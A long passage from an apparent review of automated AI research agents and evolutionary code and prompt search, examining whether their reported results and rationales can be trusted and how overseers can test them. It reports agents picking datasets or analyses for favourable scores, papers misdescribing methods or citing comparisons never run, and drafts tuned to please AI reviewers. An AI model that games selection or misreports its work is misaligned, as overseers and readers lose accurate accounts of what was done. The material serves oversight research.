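Luo and colleagues tested systems that ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may behave differently, since in the previous section's replays some agents chose an analysis largely for its result, while others given the same data hardly did so.

The researchers also found choices that had little to do with results. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four datasets from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, even though the researchers shuffled the list each time. A random pick would do that once in 4,845 runs on average. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets when it could see the best previous score on each, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. A model asked to justify such a choice in a paper could easily write that the datasets cover a good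 range of problems.

### Why the winning method works

Even if the system chose fairly and the score is accurate, the paper still has to explain why the method works, and a high score often fits several explanations. *MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) shows that looking for high scores is also a slow way to find the right explanation.

Guo trained simple classifiers to recognize handwritten digits. Their accuracy could come from the shape of the digit or from two planted shortcuts, which are extra features that help predict the answer. Six possible explanations each gave a different mix of these influences. A program had to identify the right one by choosing from seven experiments, such as removing a shortcut or scrambling the image. One version of the program always chose the experiment in which it expected the highest accuracy. Another chose the experiment whose predicted results differed most across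 the six explanations. After one experiment, the second version had the right explanation 88.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the first.

If all six explanations predict 95% accuracy in an experiment, a result of 95% doesn't help to choose between them. Guo's program had a complete list of explanations, which is rare in real research. The ablations in The AI Scientist v2 can provide evidence for choosing between explanations if the explanation in the paper depends on their results.

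### What auditors can find

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect problems like these when told what kind of flaw to look for. For each of four flaws, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the code and the logs of the whole process.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
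|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of performance | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test performance | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little or no better than guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. For selection by test performance, it flagged 32% of the projects that had the flaw and 25% of those that didn't. With logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%, which is a real improvement but still misses a third of the flawed projects. False alarms matter more when the flaw is less common than in this test. If one project in five had it, only about 38% of the flags raised with logs and code would be correct.

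Two of the flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For the flaw of using test data in training, they also changed the logs to match, which may have made it easier to find than a natural one. A newer model would probably do better with the logs, but it could do little more with the paper alone if the paper doesn't mention the experiments the system discarded.

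People who read only the paper can also miss flaws in the experiment. The workshop reviewers gave the accepted paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. They also found a caption that misdescribed a graph, and another graph that contradicted the text. The two reviews they published mention none of this. According to their summary, all the reviewers wanted a clearer justification of why the penalty should help. A better rationale might have raised the scores, but it would not have fixed the overlap. One paper is little evidence of how often readers miss such problems.

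Some papers describe the winning experiment incorrectly. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial coding agents produce 117 papers, then checked each paper's numbers against the recorded results and its methods and settings against the code. They found mismatches in 5% of the papers by Codex (running GPT-5.4), 31% of those by Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and 77% of those by Kimi Code (K2.5). In some cases an agent reported a comparison it had never run.

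In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers from five systems, including The AI Scientist v2 and their own system, also called ScientistOne. Language models compared the method described in each paper with the code and counted only fundamental differences as mismatches. The description matched the code in 14 of ScientistOne's 15 papers and in 20% to 80% of the other systems' papers, depending on the system. ScientistOne links every factual claim in a draft to a source, such as a line in a log, and removes claims that it can't support.

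That protects well against invented results, but not against selection. ScientistOne also writes its paper about the highest-scoring solution, after discarding any that break the rules of the task. None of the four checks in the audit covers how many solutions the system tried, so a paper can have a source for every number and still make the method look better than it is.

Automated auditors also miss problems. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) examines 271 problems in data-analysis projects that human reviewers found and four AI reviewers all missed. The two largest groups were problems with the report's argument and with its interpretation of the statistics, such as rejecting one hypothesis and then treating the same p-value as proof of another. An auditor that checks numbers against logs could easily miss an error like that.

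Logs are also often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that 20 had released their code, but only nine had released their random seeds or run records. It counted 16 that disclosed how they selected results, but that figure is uncertain because a second person, who classified ten of the systems from abstracts alone, agreed with the first person on six.

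### When the filter reads the paper

In the email system, the rationale comes after the choice and can't affect it. But in Agent Laboratory, automated reviewers score the drafts, and the scores influence which version is kept. If convincing drafts score higher than accurate ones, the system will select for persuasiveness, in Sober's sense of "selection for", even though nobody instructed it to.

Automated reviewers seem to score papers more generously than people do. Agent Laboratory's papers averaged 6.1 out of 10 from its automated reviewer and 3.8 from ten doctoral students. Part of that gap may come from general leniency, and part from the system having revised its drafts to suit a reviewer of the same kind.

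Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, slightly above its average for human submissions to ICLR, and Codex's papers 4.93. Other AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and logs gave averages of about 4.60 and 4.51, nearly eliminating Claude Code's lead over Codex. Because both the reviewers and the evidence changed, it isn't clear how much of the drop came from seeing the files.

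The clearest evidence comes from a preregistered study, *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026), which used two databases that record how thousands of neural networks performed. Language models proposed hypotheses about these networks, for example that a certain change to a network helps more when another part has a certain form. Yang and Shi could look up whether each hypothesis was true. They also had an optimizer adjust how the hypotheses were generated to raise a judge model's ratings of their novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three generators on both databases, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46% to 68%.

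This result comes from one optimized procedure, so another attempt might turn out better or worse. It also doesn't prove that persuasive wording misled the judge. On one of the two databases, the drop may be partly due to a shift toward kinds of hypotheses that are less often true. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes isolating the effect of wording by giving model judges a positive, a mixed and a negative write-up of the same facts and comparing the scores.

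### Choosing hypotheses before testing them

Selection can also make hypotheses better. In the same study, Yang and Shi tested a procedure in which Claude Sonnet drafts 30 hypotheses and then, in a separate step, keeps ten. It chooses before it sees any results, so the winner's curse can't inflate a score.

They measured success by comparing the hypotheses with probabilities assigned by a panel of other models. A hypothesis that the panel gives a 30% chance adds 0.7 to the total if it is true and subtracts 0.3 if it is false. A positive total means the hypotheses were true more often than the panel predicted. Selecting ten out of 30 raised the total by 1.77 per run compared with asking for ten directly, and the share of true hypotheses rose from 79% to 83%.

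The finding holds for one generator and one database. The same hypotheses also turned up in many runs, and accounting for this repetition widens the 90% interval for the gain from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30.

Sonnet was instructed to keep hypotheses that it thought at least 55% likely but expected other models to doubt. When Yang and Shi asked it separately how likely the hypotheses were, it gave 55% or more to only 27% of those it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. The selection helped, but apparently not because Sonnet followed the stated rule. Quoting the instructions to explain why the method worked would therefore give a plausible reason that the evidence doesn't support.

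### Whether agents change their minds

A system that openly revises its hypotheses when evidence contradicts them has less need to rewrite them afterward. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analyzed written records of agents working on scientific tasks, drawing on more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In 68% of the records, the agents gathered evidence but did not use it. In 71%, they never updated a belief, and in 26%, they revised one because a test had refuted it.

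Some of this behavior is reasonable. An agent that follows a standard procedure may have nothing to revise, and an agent whose first guess was right has no reason to abandon it. But on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents still ignored evidence in 60% of the records, and in 63% they stated hypotheses without designing a test for them. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, which are no longer the strongest available. Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the steps, and the labels describe what the agents wrote, which may differ from what influenced them.

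*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes more encouraging behavior in two case studies. The researchers read all the code the agents had submitted and the raw logs of their language model calls. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more attractive. The agents dropped their initial claims, which would have been more attractive, in favor of negative results. Some of the researchers' collaborators objected that settling on a negative result too early is also a kind of shortcut. Two projects are too few to establish how common this honesty is, but they show that a system can write a paper without making its result look better than it was.

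### Keeping a log of hypotheses

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose that agents record every hypothesis as they work. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives each hypothesis its own entry with a statement, the agent's probability for it, and a history that the agent can add to but not erase. The probability can change only when the agent attaches evidence that passes a check. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. If it can't test a hypothesis further, it has to give a reason for setting it aside.

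In one project, the agent had to explain which crystal structures a simulation favored for a family of compounds. It first assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on the electrons, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It then proposed a refined version, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Both failures remain in the log, though a paper about the final rule could easily leave them out.

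Such a log makes HARKing much easier to detect. An overseer can see which earlier results a hypothesis grew out of. If the system also records every experiment, the overseer can compare timestamps to check whether the agent entered the hypothesis only after running the experiment. The log doesn't show why the model thought of the hypothesis, and the probabilities are the model's own estimates.

There is still little evidence that the log improves research. Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three runs that used the protocol with three runs of an ordinary planning agent. The planning agent never recorded a change of belief, but it had no tool for doing so.

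The logs also contain a warning sign. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 finished as supported. When the agent merged hypotheses, it gave the new ones an average starting probability of 0.81, which is already enough to count as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have been right to be confident, or may not have tested these hypotheses hard enough. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends using agents mainly for experiments that try to prove hypotheses false. An overseer with the log could have another agent try to refute the hypotheses that started above 0.7.

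## Programs kept by evolutionary search

Agent Laboratory improves the code for its experiments by editing its best programs and keeping the versions that score well. Evolutionary coding agents run the same loop, but their product is the program itself, which might be a rule for assigning jobs to computers or a procedure for a geometry problem. Many also store a few sentences with each program describing the idea behind it. The final program can be hundreds of lines long, so an overseer will probably read those sentences first and may take them as the reason the program was selected.

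### How the loop works

A person supplies a starting program, called the seed, and an evaluator, which is a script that runs a program and gives it a score. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, divide the rest into five steps that repeat until the budget runs out:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, plus a few other programs as inspiration.
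2. It builds a prompt from them.
3. A language model writes a changed version of the parent, called the child.
4. The evaluator runs the child and scores it.
5. The system adds the child to the database and updates the settings that guide the next pick.

High scorers are more likely to become parents. As in Neander's lottery, selection therefore affects what the model writes next.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system published in 2024, made this approach well known. It evolved only code. One of its tasks was bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must be fitted into as few bins as possible, and it used about a million model queries to find a rule for this. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reported a rule that did better on four of six test sets and took about 2,000 queries to find. In that system, the model describes its idea in a few sentences, called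 a "thought", and then writes the code. The database stores the thought, the code and the score together. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, applied the approach to whole codebases in 2025, and open-source successors such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA soon followed.

### Where the written idea enters

The written idea goes into the prompt for the next program. The evaluator in *Evolution of Heuristics* only runs the code on sample problems, so replacing the idea with unrelated text would not change the score of the program it describes.

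Later systems give written ideas a larger role but keep this separation. *SeaEvo* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a strategy description to every program in an existing system and leaves the system's evaluation and choice of parents unchanged. The model sees only the descriptions and scores of the inspiration programs, not their code. A wrong description can therefore mislead later edits without lowering its own program's score. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) applies the same separation to a model that writes programs to edit its own weights. The system accepts an edit only if it does well on 500 problems that the model cannot read.

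A model may write its reasons for a change before or after the program is scored. In *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026), the model writes a hypothesis for each change along with the code. If the program does well, later prompts can include its hypotheses, which the paper describes as ones "that proved effective". But the evaluator tests only the whole program, so if a child program has four changes and a better score, all four hypotheses appear to have worked, even if three of the changes did nothing.

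Ideas written after the score have the same status as the paragraph about candidate 13. The prompt in *PathWise* (2026) includes two programs, identifies the one that did better, and requests design hints in fewer than 30 words. *SimpleEvol* (2026) instructs its agent to analyze after each experiment why the design worked or failed. The agent may check its explanations with further experiments but doesn't have to.

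Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *AGAR*, describe evolutionary search as assigning credit "by survival rather than by attribution". Their system had four modules, each with written guidelines that a model kept revising in light of the results. In 206 runs, they found that the model had in effect written new guidelines each time instead of gradually improving the old ones. The first and last versions had only 2% to 6% of their text in common by the paper's similarity measure. The system did not remove revisions that made the results worse. For two of the four modules, no part of the software read the guidelines, so their advice could not have influenced the search.

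One exception is the evaluator in *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), which is itself a language model, so its text and its score may be related. The rest of this section covers evaluators that run code.

### What the edits change

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset containing the full records of 121 runs. The runs used four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve), five language models and 16 tasks. Six tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles into a square, and ten came from programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs. The paper also presents EvoReplay, software that can return to any point in a run, change something and run it again.

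A language model labeled every edit with one or more of nine types:

| Edit type | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers or settings, with the algorithm unchanged |
| Local refinement | A detail within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | A core part, which a different approach replaces |
| Composition | A new part, added alongside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Speed, with the same output |
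| Bug fix | A defect |
| Pruning | A part, which the edit removes |
| Refactor | The layout of the code, with the same behavior |
| External dependency | An outside software library, added or removed |

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but the types most likely to raise the score were rarer. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits involving an outside library, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. The outside-library figure is the least certain, because it is based on 104 edits and this was the only type on which the labeling model and a human checker did not agree well.

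Tuning still appears to matter. It was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score for their run as among edits in general. About two-thirds of all edits had more than one label, so a single edit often introduced a new part and changed several numbers. A score for the whole program cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

One of the paper's examples shows that an edit's label can be a poor explanation of why the score rose. The edit moved a definition in a contest program ahead of the code that used it. The algorithm stayed the same, yet the score rose by 9,248 points, probably because the parent did not compile and scored nothing. In a different system, an edit for the same contest problem added a new search operator and retuned some numbers, and the score rose by 9,252 points. The two gains are so close that the second parent may have been broken too. If so, a rationale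 that attributed the gain to the new operator would be wrong, because the gain came from a repair.

Runs also returned to earlier code. In the median run, about 30% of the lines that edits added had previously been deleted from the same lineage. In one run on a geometry problem, edits changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back a few iterations later, and then repeated the cycle. The 30% may overstate exact repetition because, according to an appendix, it also counts changes to comments and lines that differ only in their numbers. Even so, a description that presents a restored line as a new idea would misstate its history.

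Other research also finds that progress comes mostly in small steps. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 older language models on eight tasks. The models that ended with the best scores tended to improve them often and by small amounts, while the novelty of a model's proposals did not predict how well it did. The link between frequent improvements and a high final score is partly automatic, because a run reaches a high score by improving, but this problem does not affect the finding about novelty.

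Sometimes the important idea was already in the prompt. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that the knowledge people put into prompts can strongly affect how efficiently a search runs. The circle-packing prompt that Luo and colleagues used includes the hint that dense packings often have hexagonal patterns. If the winning program has a hexagonal pattern, the model may have proposed it simply because a person suggested it.

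### Replaying the best moments

Pelleriti and colleagues picked 36 events in which a run had reached a new best score. For each one, they gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The replays almost always produced a working program but hardly ever the same program, and they typically reached 76% of the original score.

The paper concludes that the gains are broadly reproducible even though the programs are not. That may overstate how reproducible the gains are, because the 76% includes what the parent had already achieved. If a parent scores 95 and its child scores 100, a replay that copies the parent gets 95% of the child's score and none of the gain. In one of the paper's examples, the replays reached 96% of the original score, and the researchers labeled the pattern "parent-revert". A better measure would be the share of the improvement that the replays recovered.

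The winner's curse may also explain part of the shortfall from 100%, since each of the 36 events was the best result so far in its run.

Still, the replays give some evidence about why the model proposed the winning program. The prompt made a range of programs likely, and random sampling determined which one appeared. A rationale that presents the winning program's details as the only way to carry out the idea omits the role of chance.

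### Retuning one program from the middle of a run

In a separate experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and changed only their numerical constants, such as step sizes and the number of restarts. A language model read each program once and proposed up to eight constants to tune, with a range for each. A standard optimization method then tried 24 combinations, starting with eight random ones and using the results to choose the rest.

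Retuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 13 of the 15 programs that the paper compares with their full runs, the retuned score matched or beat the best score that the run eventually reached. The largest gain was on a problem of placing points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. The full run had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and a retuned program from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

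In those runs, 24 trials of different numbers could therefore have largely replaced the later edits. The structure of the programs may still have mattered, since each retuned program kept the structure it had gained in the first part of its run. The result covers only 15 comparisons, all on mathematical tasks.

Pelleriti and colleagues studied edits and scores, not the reasons models gave for them, so any conclusion about rationales is an inference. A rationale for a final program is likely to mention a structural idea, because a statement like "we changed the cooling rate to 0.99988" explains little. If that idea entered late in the run, these results are a reason to doubt that the score depended on it.

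### Gains that disappeared on private tests

The programming contests have public tests, which guided the search, and private tests, which the organizers use for the final ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues scored the seed and each run's best program on the public tests against the private tests. The table gives the change in contest rating points for four of the ten problems. A dash means there was no usable score.

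| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
| ahc024 | 0 | – | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| ahc027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

In nine of the 30 cases counted, the private score fell although the public score rose. Most of these drops were small, but three exceeded 200 points. On problem ahc024, two systems both improved on the public tests, but one gained about as many private points as the other lost. A rationale written from the public scores could have sounded equally good for both programs.

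Lin and colleagues found a smaller loss when they evolved programs that rank search results. Averaged over 12 datasets, their method raised the quality score from 0.251 to 0.400 on the data that guided the search, and from 0.257 to 0.346 on held-out data, so about 60% of the gain carried over. On one dataset of programming questions, the score rose from 0.322 to 0.424 on the search data but did not change on the held-out data. Any explanation of why that program ranks results better would describe an improvement that does not appear on new data.

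### Testing a rationale against the filter

An overseer who has the program and the evaluator can test a rationale directly. The test has four steps:

1. Find the component that the rationale names, such as a function, and take it out or put the parent's version back.
2. Retune the constants of this reduced program. Retune the complete program too, with the same number of trials.
3. Run both on the selection data, which are the data that guided the search.
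4. Run both on held-out data, once, after all the tuning is finished.

Retuning a program's constants after removing a component matters because the search chose those constants with the component in place. Without retuning, the program can fail because its constants no longer suit it, which would make the component look more important than it is. Tuning only the reduced program, and not the original, would bias the test toward making the component look less important.

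Suppose a company cuts round parts from metal sheets and evolves a program that arranges them. The score is the share of each sheet that the company can use, averaged over 40 past orders. The winning program scores 84.0%, its parent scored 81.0%, and the best rival scored 83.2%. According to the rationale, the gain comes from a "new geometric structure" that places small parts in rings around large ones. The edit that added the rings also changed five constants. The company keeps 400 other orders as held-out data and gets these results:

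| Version of the program | 40 orders used for selection | 400 held-out orders |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Winner | 84.0% | 82.6% |
| Winner without rings | 79.6% | 79.1% |
| Winner without rings, retuned | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| Winner with rings, retuned | 84.1% | 82.6% |

The program without rings scores 83.9% after its constants are retuned, so better constants alone reproduce 2.9 of the 3.0 points that the winner gained over its parent. Removing the rings without retuning lowers the score by 4.4 points, so that test alone seems to confirm the rationale.

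The results on the 40 orders bear on why the program was selected. The filter kept it because its score of 84.0 was higher than 83.2. The program needed the rings to pass with the constants it happened to have, but a program without rings could also have passed if the search had found the right constants for it.

When both versions are tuned, the rings make no measurable difference on the 400 new orders, so they are not the reason the program is better than its parent. The company could find out which constants matter by changing them one at a time.

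The table doesn't show why the model proposed the edit. The model may well have written it because it was trying to place parts in rings. To check that, the company would have to rerun the generator with and without the sentence about rings in the prompt, and count how often it produced the same change. Even if the rationale accurately describes what the model was attempting, it could still be wrong about why the program works.

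If the retuned program without rings scored 83.9% on the 40 selection orders but only 80.9% on the 400 held-out orders, the new constants would suit the selection orders and little else, and the rings would be useful. If the rings helped on the selection orders but not on the held-out orders, they would have helped the program pass the filter without making it better.

The test is practical when each evaluation takes little compute. With 24 trials for each version, as in Pelleriti and colleagues' experiment, it needs about 50 evaluations, compared with 100 for a typical run. The overseer also has few edits to consider, since the line of descent from the seed to the final program had a median of six steps in the mathematical runs and four in the contest runs.

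A mathematical construction has no held-out data in the usual sense. If a program packs 26 circles into a square better than anyone has before, the packing is a real improvement even if the explanation for it is wrong. But an explanation that appeals to a general structure should also apply to 27 circles, and an overseer can test that by running the program on 27.

### When removing one part is not enough

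Components can depend on each other, as when a short credit history and heavy credit use together raised the risk score in the lending example. If two parts of a program do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Removing both would reveal the error. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) argues that attributing one score to many interacting components becomes unreliable as programs grow more complex. The system it describes therefore doesn't show the model the score. The model proposes several separate edits, and another part of the system decides which ones to combine.

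Lin and colleagues consider model-written accounts of what an edit did "hard to trust" and replace them with a log. After each evaluation, software lists the functions and constants that differ between the parent and child programs, along with the change in every performance measure. This log can't misdescribe an edit in the way a rationale can. However, when an edit changes five components, the log links the result to all five, so an overseer can see which components to test but still has to test them.

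Random variation can also make it hard to tell which part of a system produces its gains. Li and colleagues write that only removing modules one at a time could show this for their system. With three runs per setting, the differences were within the noise, so they did not report such a breakdown. An overseer may face the same problem, especially if the program itself uses random numbers.

Some rationales can't be tested at all. "The program balances exploration and exploitation" names no component that anyone could remove.

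### Written ideas and the code beside them

An overseer can check whether a component is in the code before testing whether it matters. Software engineers call a mismatch between a change and its description a message-code inconsistency. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) studies these mismatches in changes that AI agents submit to real software projects, and warns that agents could produce misleading explanations at scale. Checking the code for a component can catch a description of rings in a program that has none, but not a description of rings that exist without helping.

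Luo and colleagues describe a case in which the description matches the code but may not explain the score. Their Prism task is to assign AI models to processors so that no processor runs too short of memory. For 60 generations, every program in one run scored about 26. The strategy module then diagnosed a deadlock, in which full processors could not pass models to neighbors that were also full. It recommended a "destroy and repair" method that removes several models at once and places them again. At generation 64, a program using this method scored 78.

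Luo and colleagues attribute the jump to the new strategy. But scores fell back to 25 or 26 in generations 65 to 100, when the search tried modifications of the same method. The other two runs in the original experiment averaged about 26, and three additional runs scored 26, 43 and 30. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the random seed and the exact sequence of removals, but still conclude that the search had found the right direction.

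The run that scored 43 gives some support to that conclusion. But if programs with the same written strategy can score 26 or 78, the strategy can't be the whole reason for the 78. A first test would be to run the generation-64 program many times with different random seeds, on both the original assignment problems and new ones. A second would be to put the old method back and retune it. A third would be to check that the program replaces every model it removes, because losing one would lower the pressure on memory without solving the problem.

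Results were much more stable on another task, in which the programs spread the parts of a large AI model over several processors. All three runs ended within a narrow range around 0.196, compared with an average of 0.133 for the same system without written strategies. A stable gain is better evidence that something in the approach works, but it does not show what, because the evaluator rewards both an even spread and a fast program. The strategy at generation 12 emphasized the even spread, but a large later gain came when the model replaced slow loops with faster operations.

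### Whether a wrong idea can still help

One defense of these written ideas is that they are meant to guide the search, not to explain why the winning program worked. A scientist can make a discovery while following a mistaken theory, and a model might likewise write better programs because of a description that misstates why the last one worked.

There is good evidence that written ideas can help. Liu and colleagues ran several versions of their bin-packing search three times each, using GPT-3.5. The average excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins was 2.57% with code alone, 2.13% with thoughts alone and 0.66% with both. In all ten comparisons in *DeltaEvolve*, prompts with short descriptions of earlier changes led to better final scores than prompts with full programs, and they used about 37% fewer tokens on average. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a stalled search that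 progressed after the researchers added specific hints, but not with a generic prompt. When *Evolution without an Oracle* removed the judge's written comments and passed on only its score, the result on a chart-drawing benchmark fell from 59.85 to 54.30.

The benefit of having the model write text depends on how a system uses it. Luo and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately on circle packing, with three runs each. Having the model write a strategy before the code hardly changed the average score, from 2.502 to 2.504, although the best run improved more. Adding a periodic summary of which strategies were working and which had stalled, and choosing examples better, raised the average to 2.630. The summary seems to have mattered more than the strategies written for individual programs.

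Jiang and colleagues also found that the prompt may not need to include why a program did well, or even how well it did. When they removed all the scores from the prompts of an AlphaEvolve-style system but still filled the prompts with the best programs, results on five tasks stayed about the same. When they showed the scores but picked the programs at random, results fell by 9% to 46%. The model seems to produce better programs mainly by imitating those the filter kept.

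Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, offer a theory of when searching over ideas should work. Their system evolves the written ideas and treats code only as a way to test them. They derive an upper limit on how far each kind of search can fall short of the best possible program when it chooses on the basis of *n* sample problems:

- searching over code: √(I(program; data) / 2*n*)
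- searching over ideas: δ + √(I(idea; data) / 2*n*)

The term I measures how much information the final choice contains about the sample problems, and so how closely the search has fitted them. A short idea usually contains less of this information than a long program, which makes the second square root smaller. The drawback is that performance can drop, by at most δ, when a standard implementation of the idea replaces the program. These are limits, not predictions, but they are consistent with the experiments in which ideas helped programs work on new problems.

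δ also indicates how well an idea could explain a winning program. If δ is small, programs with the same idea perform about equally well, and the idea accounts for most of the score. If δ is large, the score depends on details that the idea leaves out, as it apparently did in the Prism run.

None of these experiments compares accurate ideas with inaccurate ones, so they don't show whether an idea helps the search less when it misdescribes the selected program. A direct test would swap the ideas of programs with similar scores and measure whether the search slowed down.

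## Prompt rewrites accepted because a test score rose

In an evolutionary search, the written idea accompanies the program, but the evaluator runs only the program. A prompt is text that a model reads, so when a system improves a prompt, its explanation of what was wrong with the old version can end up in the new one.

Suppose the company with the complaint emails now prompts a language model to label each email. A second model reads some of the emails that the first one got wrong and writes that the labeler misses sarcastic complaints because the prompt doesn't mention sarcasm. It then adds a paragraph about sarcasm to the prompt. A script scores both prompts on a small fixed set of emails and keeps the new one if its score is higher. When the score rises, the company could easily take that as confirmation of the second model's diagnosis.

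### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a well-known system of this kind. GEPA can also improve code, but they designed it mainly for prompts. It divides the training examples into a feedback set and a validation set, then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool. Prompts that have the best score on many individual validation examples are more likely to be picked.
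2. It runs this prompt on a few examples from the feedback set and collects the model's reasoning, answers, scores and any error messages.
3. A language model reads this material, reflects on which parts of the prompt caused the successes and failures, and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few examples and discards it if the score hasn't risen.
5. If the score has risen, GEPA scores the new prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

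At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2 on separate test data.

One of these benchmarks requires a system to search for documents twice before it answers a question. The original prompt for the second search was a single line. GEPA's version has a section called "Key Observations and Lessons". One lesson is that the first search often finds documents about only one of the relevant subjects, so the second query should target what is missing. The section gives a sensible account of what had gone wrong.

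These lessons can affect the score because the model reads them. But the filter measures only how the model behaves after reading them, whether or not they are true, and that behavior can depend on wording in ways that are hard to predict. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, looking for additions that lower the score without changing the task. The resulting prompt for competition mathematics included trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

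### How much of a measured gain is real

Suppose the true effects of rewrites vary around zero with variance τ², and measurement adds noise with variance σ². The expected true gain of a rewrite is then

measured gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The fraction is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between rewrites. Multiplying by it is called shrinkage.

For example, suppose true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 2 points (τ = 2), the test has 64 examples, and accuracy is about 70%. The noise is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 64), or about 5.7 points. The fraction of a measured gain expected to be real is 4 / (4 + 32.8), or about 0.11, so for a measured gain of 8 points, the expected true gain is about 0.9 points. On 64 examples, 8 points is about five more correct answers. A true gain of 8 points would be four standard deviations above the average, so a small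 effect plus luck is a much more likely explanation.

This calculation assumes that true effects and noise are independent and both follow bell curves, with the true effects centered on zero. It also treats the old prompt's accuracy as known, since 5.7 points is the noise in one score. If the company tested each prompt on a separate set of 64 emails, the variance of the noise would double, and the estimated true gain behind the 8-point rise would be about 0.5 points.

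Most systems score both prompts on the same examples, so only the examples that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. If these make up a share *q* of the examples and the true difference is small, the variance of the measured difference is about *q*/64. With *q* at 10%, the noise is 4.0 points and the measured gain is worth about 1.6. With *q* at 20%, the noise is 5.6 points and the gain is worth 0.9 again.

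The assumption that effects center on zero is often wrong. Hu and Tang tested rewrites on held-out data and found that after the first round, only 4% to 39% improved on the current prompt, depending on the setting. The average effect was negative in every setting, from −0.2 to −13.5 points. If the average effect is *m*, the expected true gain becomes *m* plus the fraction times (measured gain − *m*). With *m* = −3 and the other numbers unchanged, a rewrite that measures 8 points better is expected to make the prompt 1.8 points worse.

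Shrinking a score gain toward zero can understate the effect of the first rewrite of a crude prompt. It would have done so in one run, where the first rewrites of a one-sentence prompt added 26 points on average.

### Measured and real gains in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang's October 2026 study included 336 preregistered runs of loops like the company's. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying banking messages and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, a small Qwen model saw the current prompt and four mistakes, and wrote four rewrites. Software kept the best rewrite if it beat the current prompt on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 examples. Hu and Tang measured the real gain on another 600 examples. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the measurement, not the mistakes the model had to diagnose.

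In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out data. When they used 16 examples to select the winner, its true lead over the average rewrite in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. A model based on the shrinkage formula predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.06 across selection sets of 8 to 256 examples.

They also ran GEPA with a current small model, using five runs for each row of this table:

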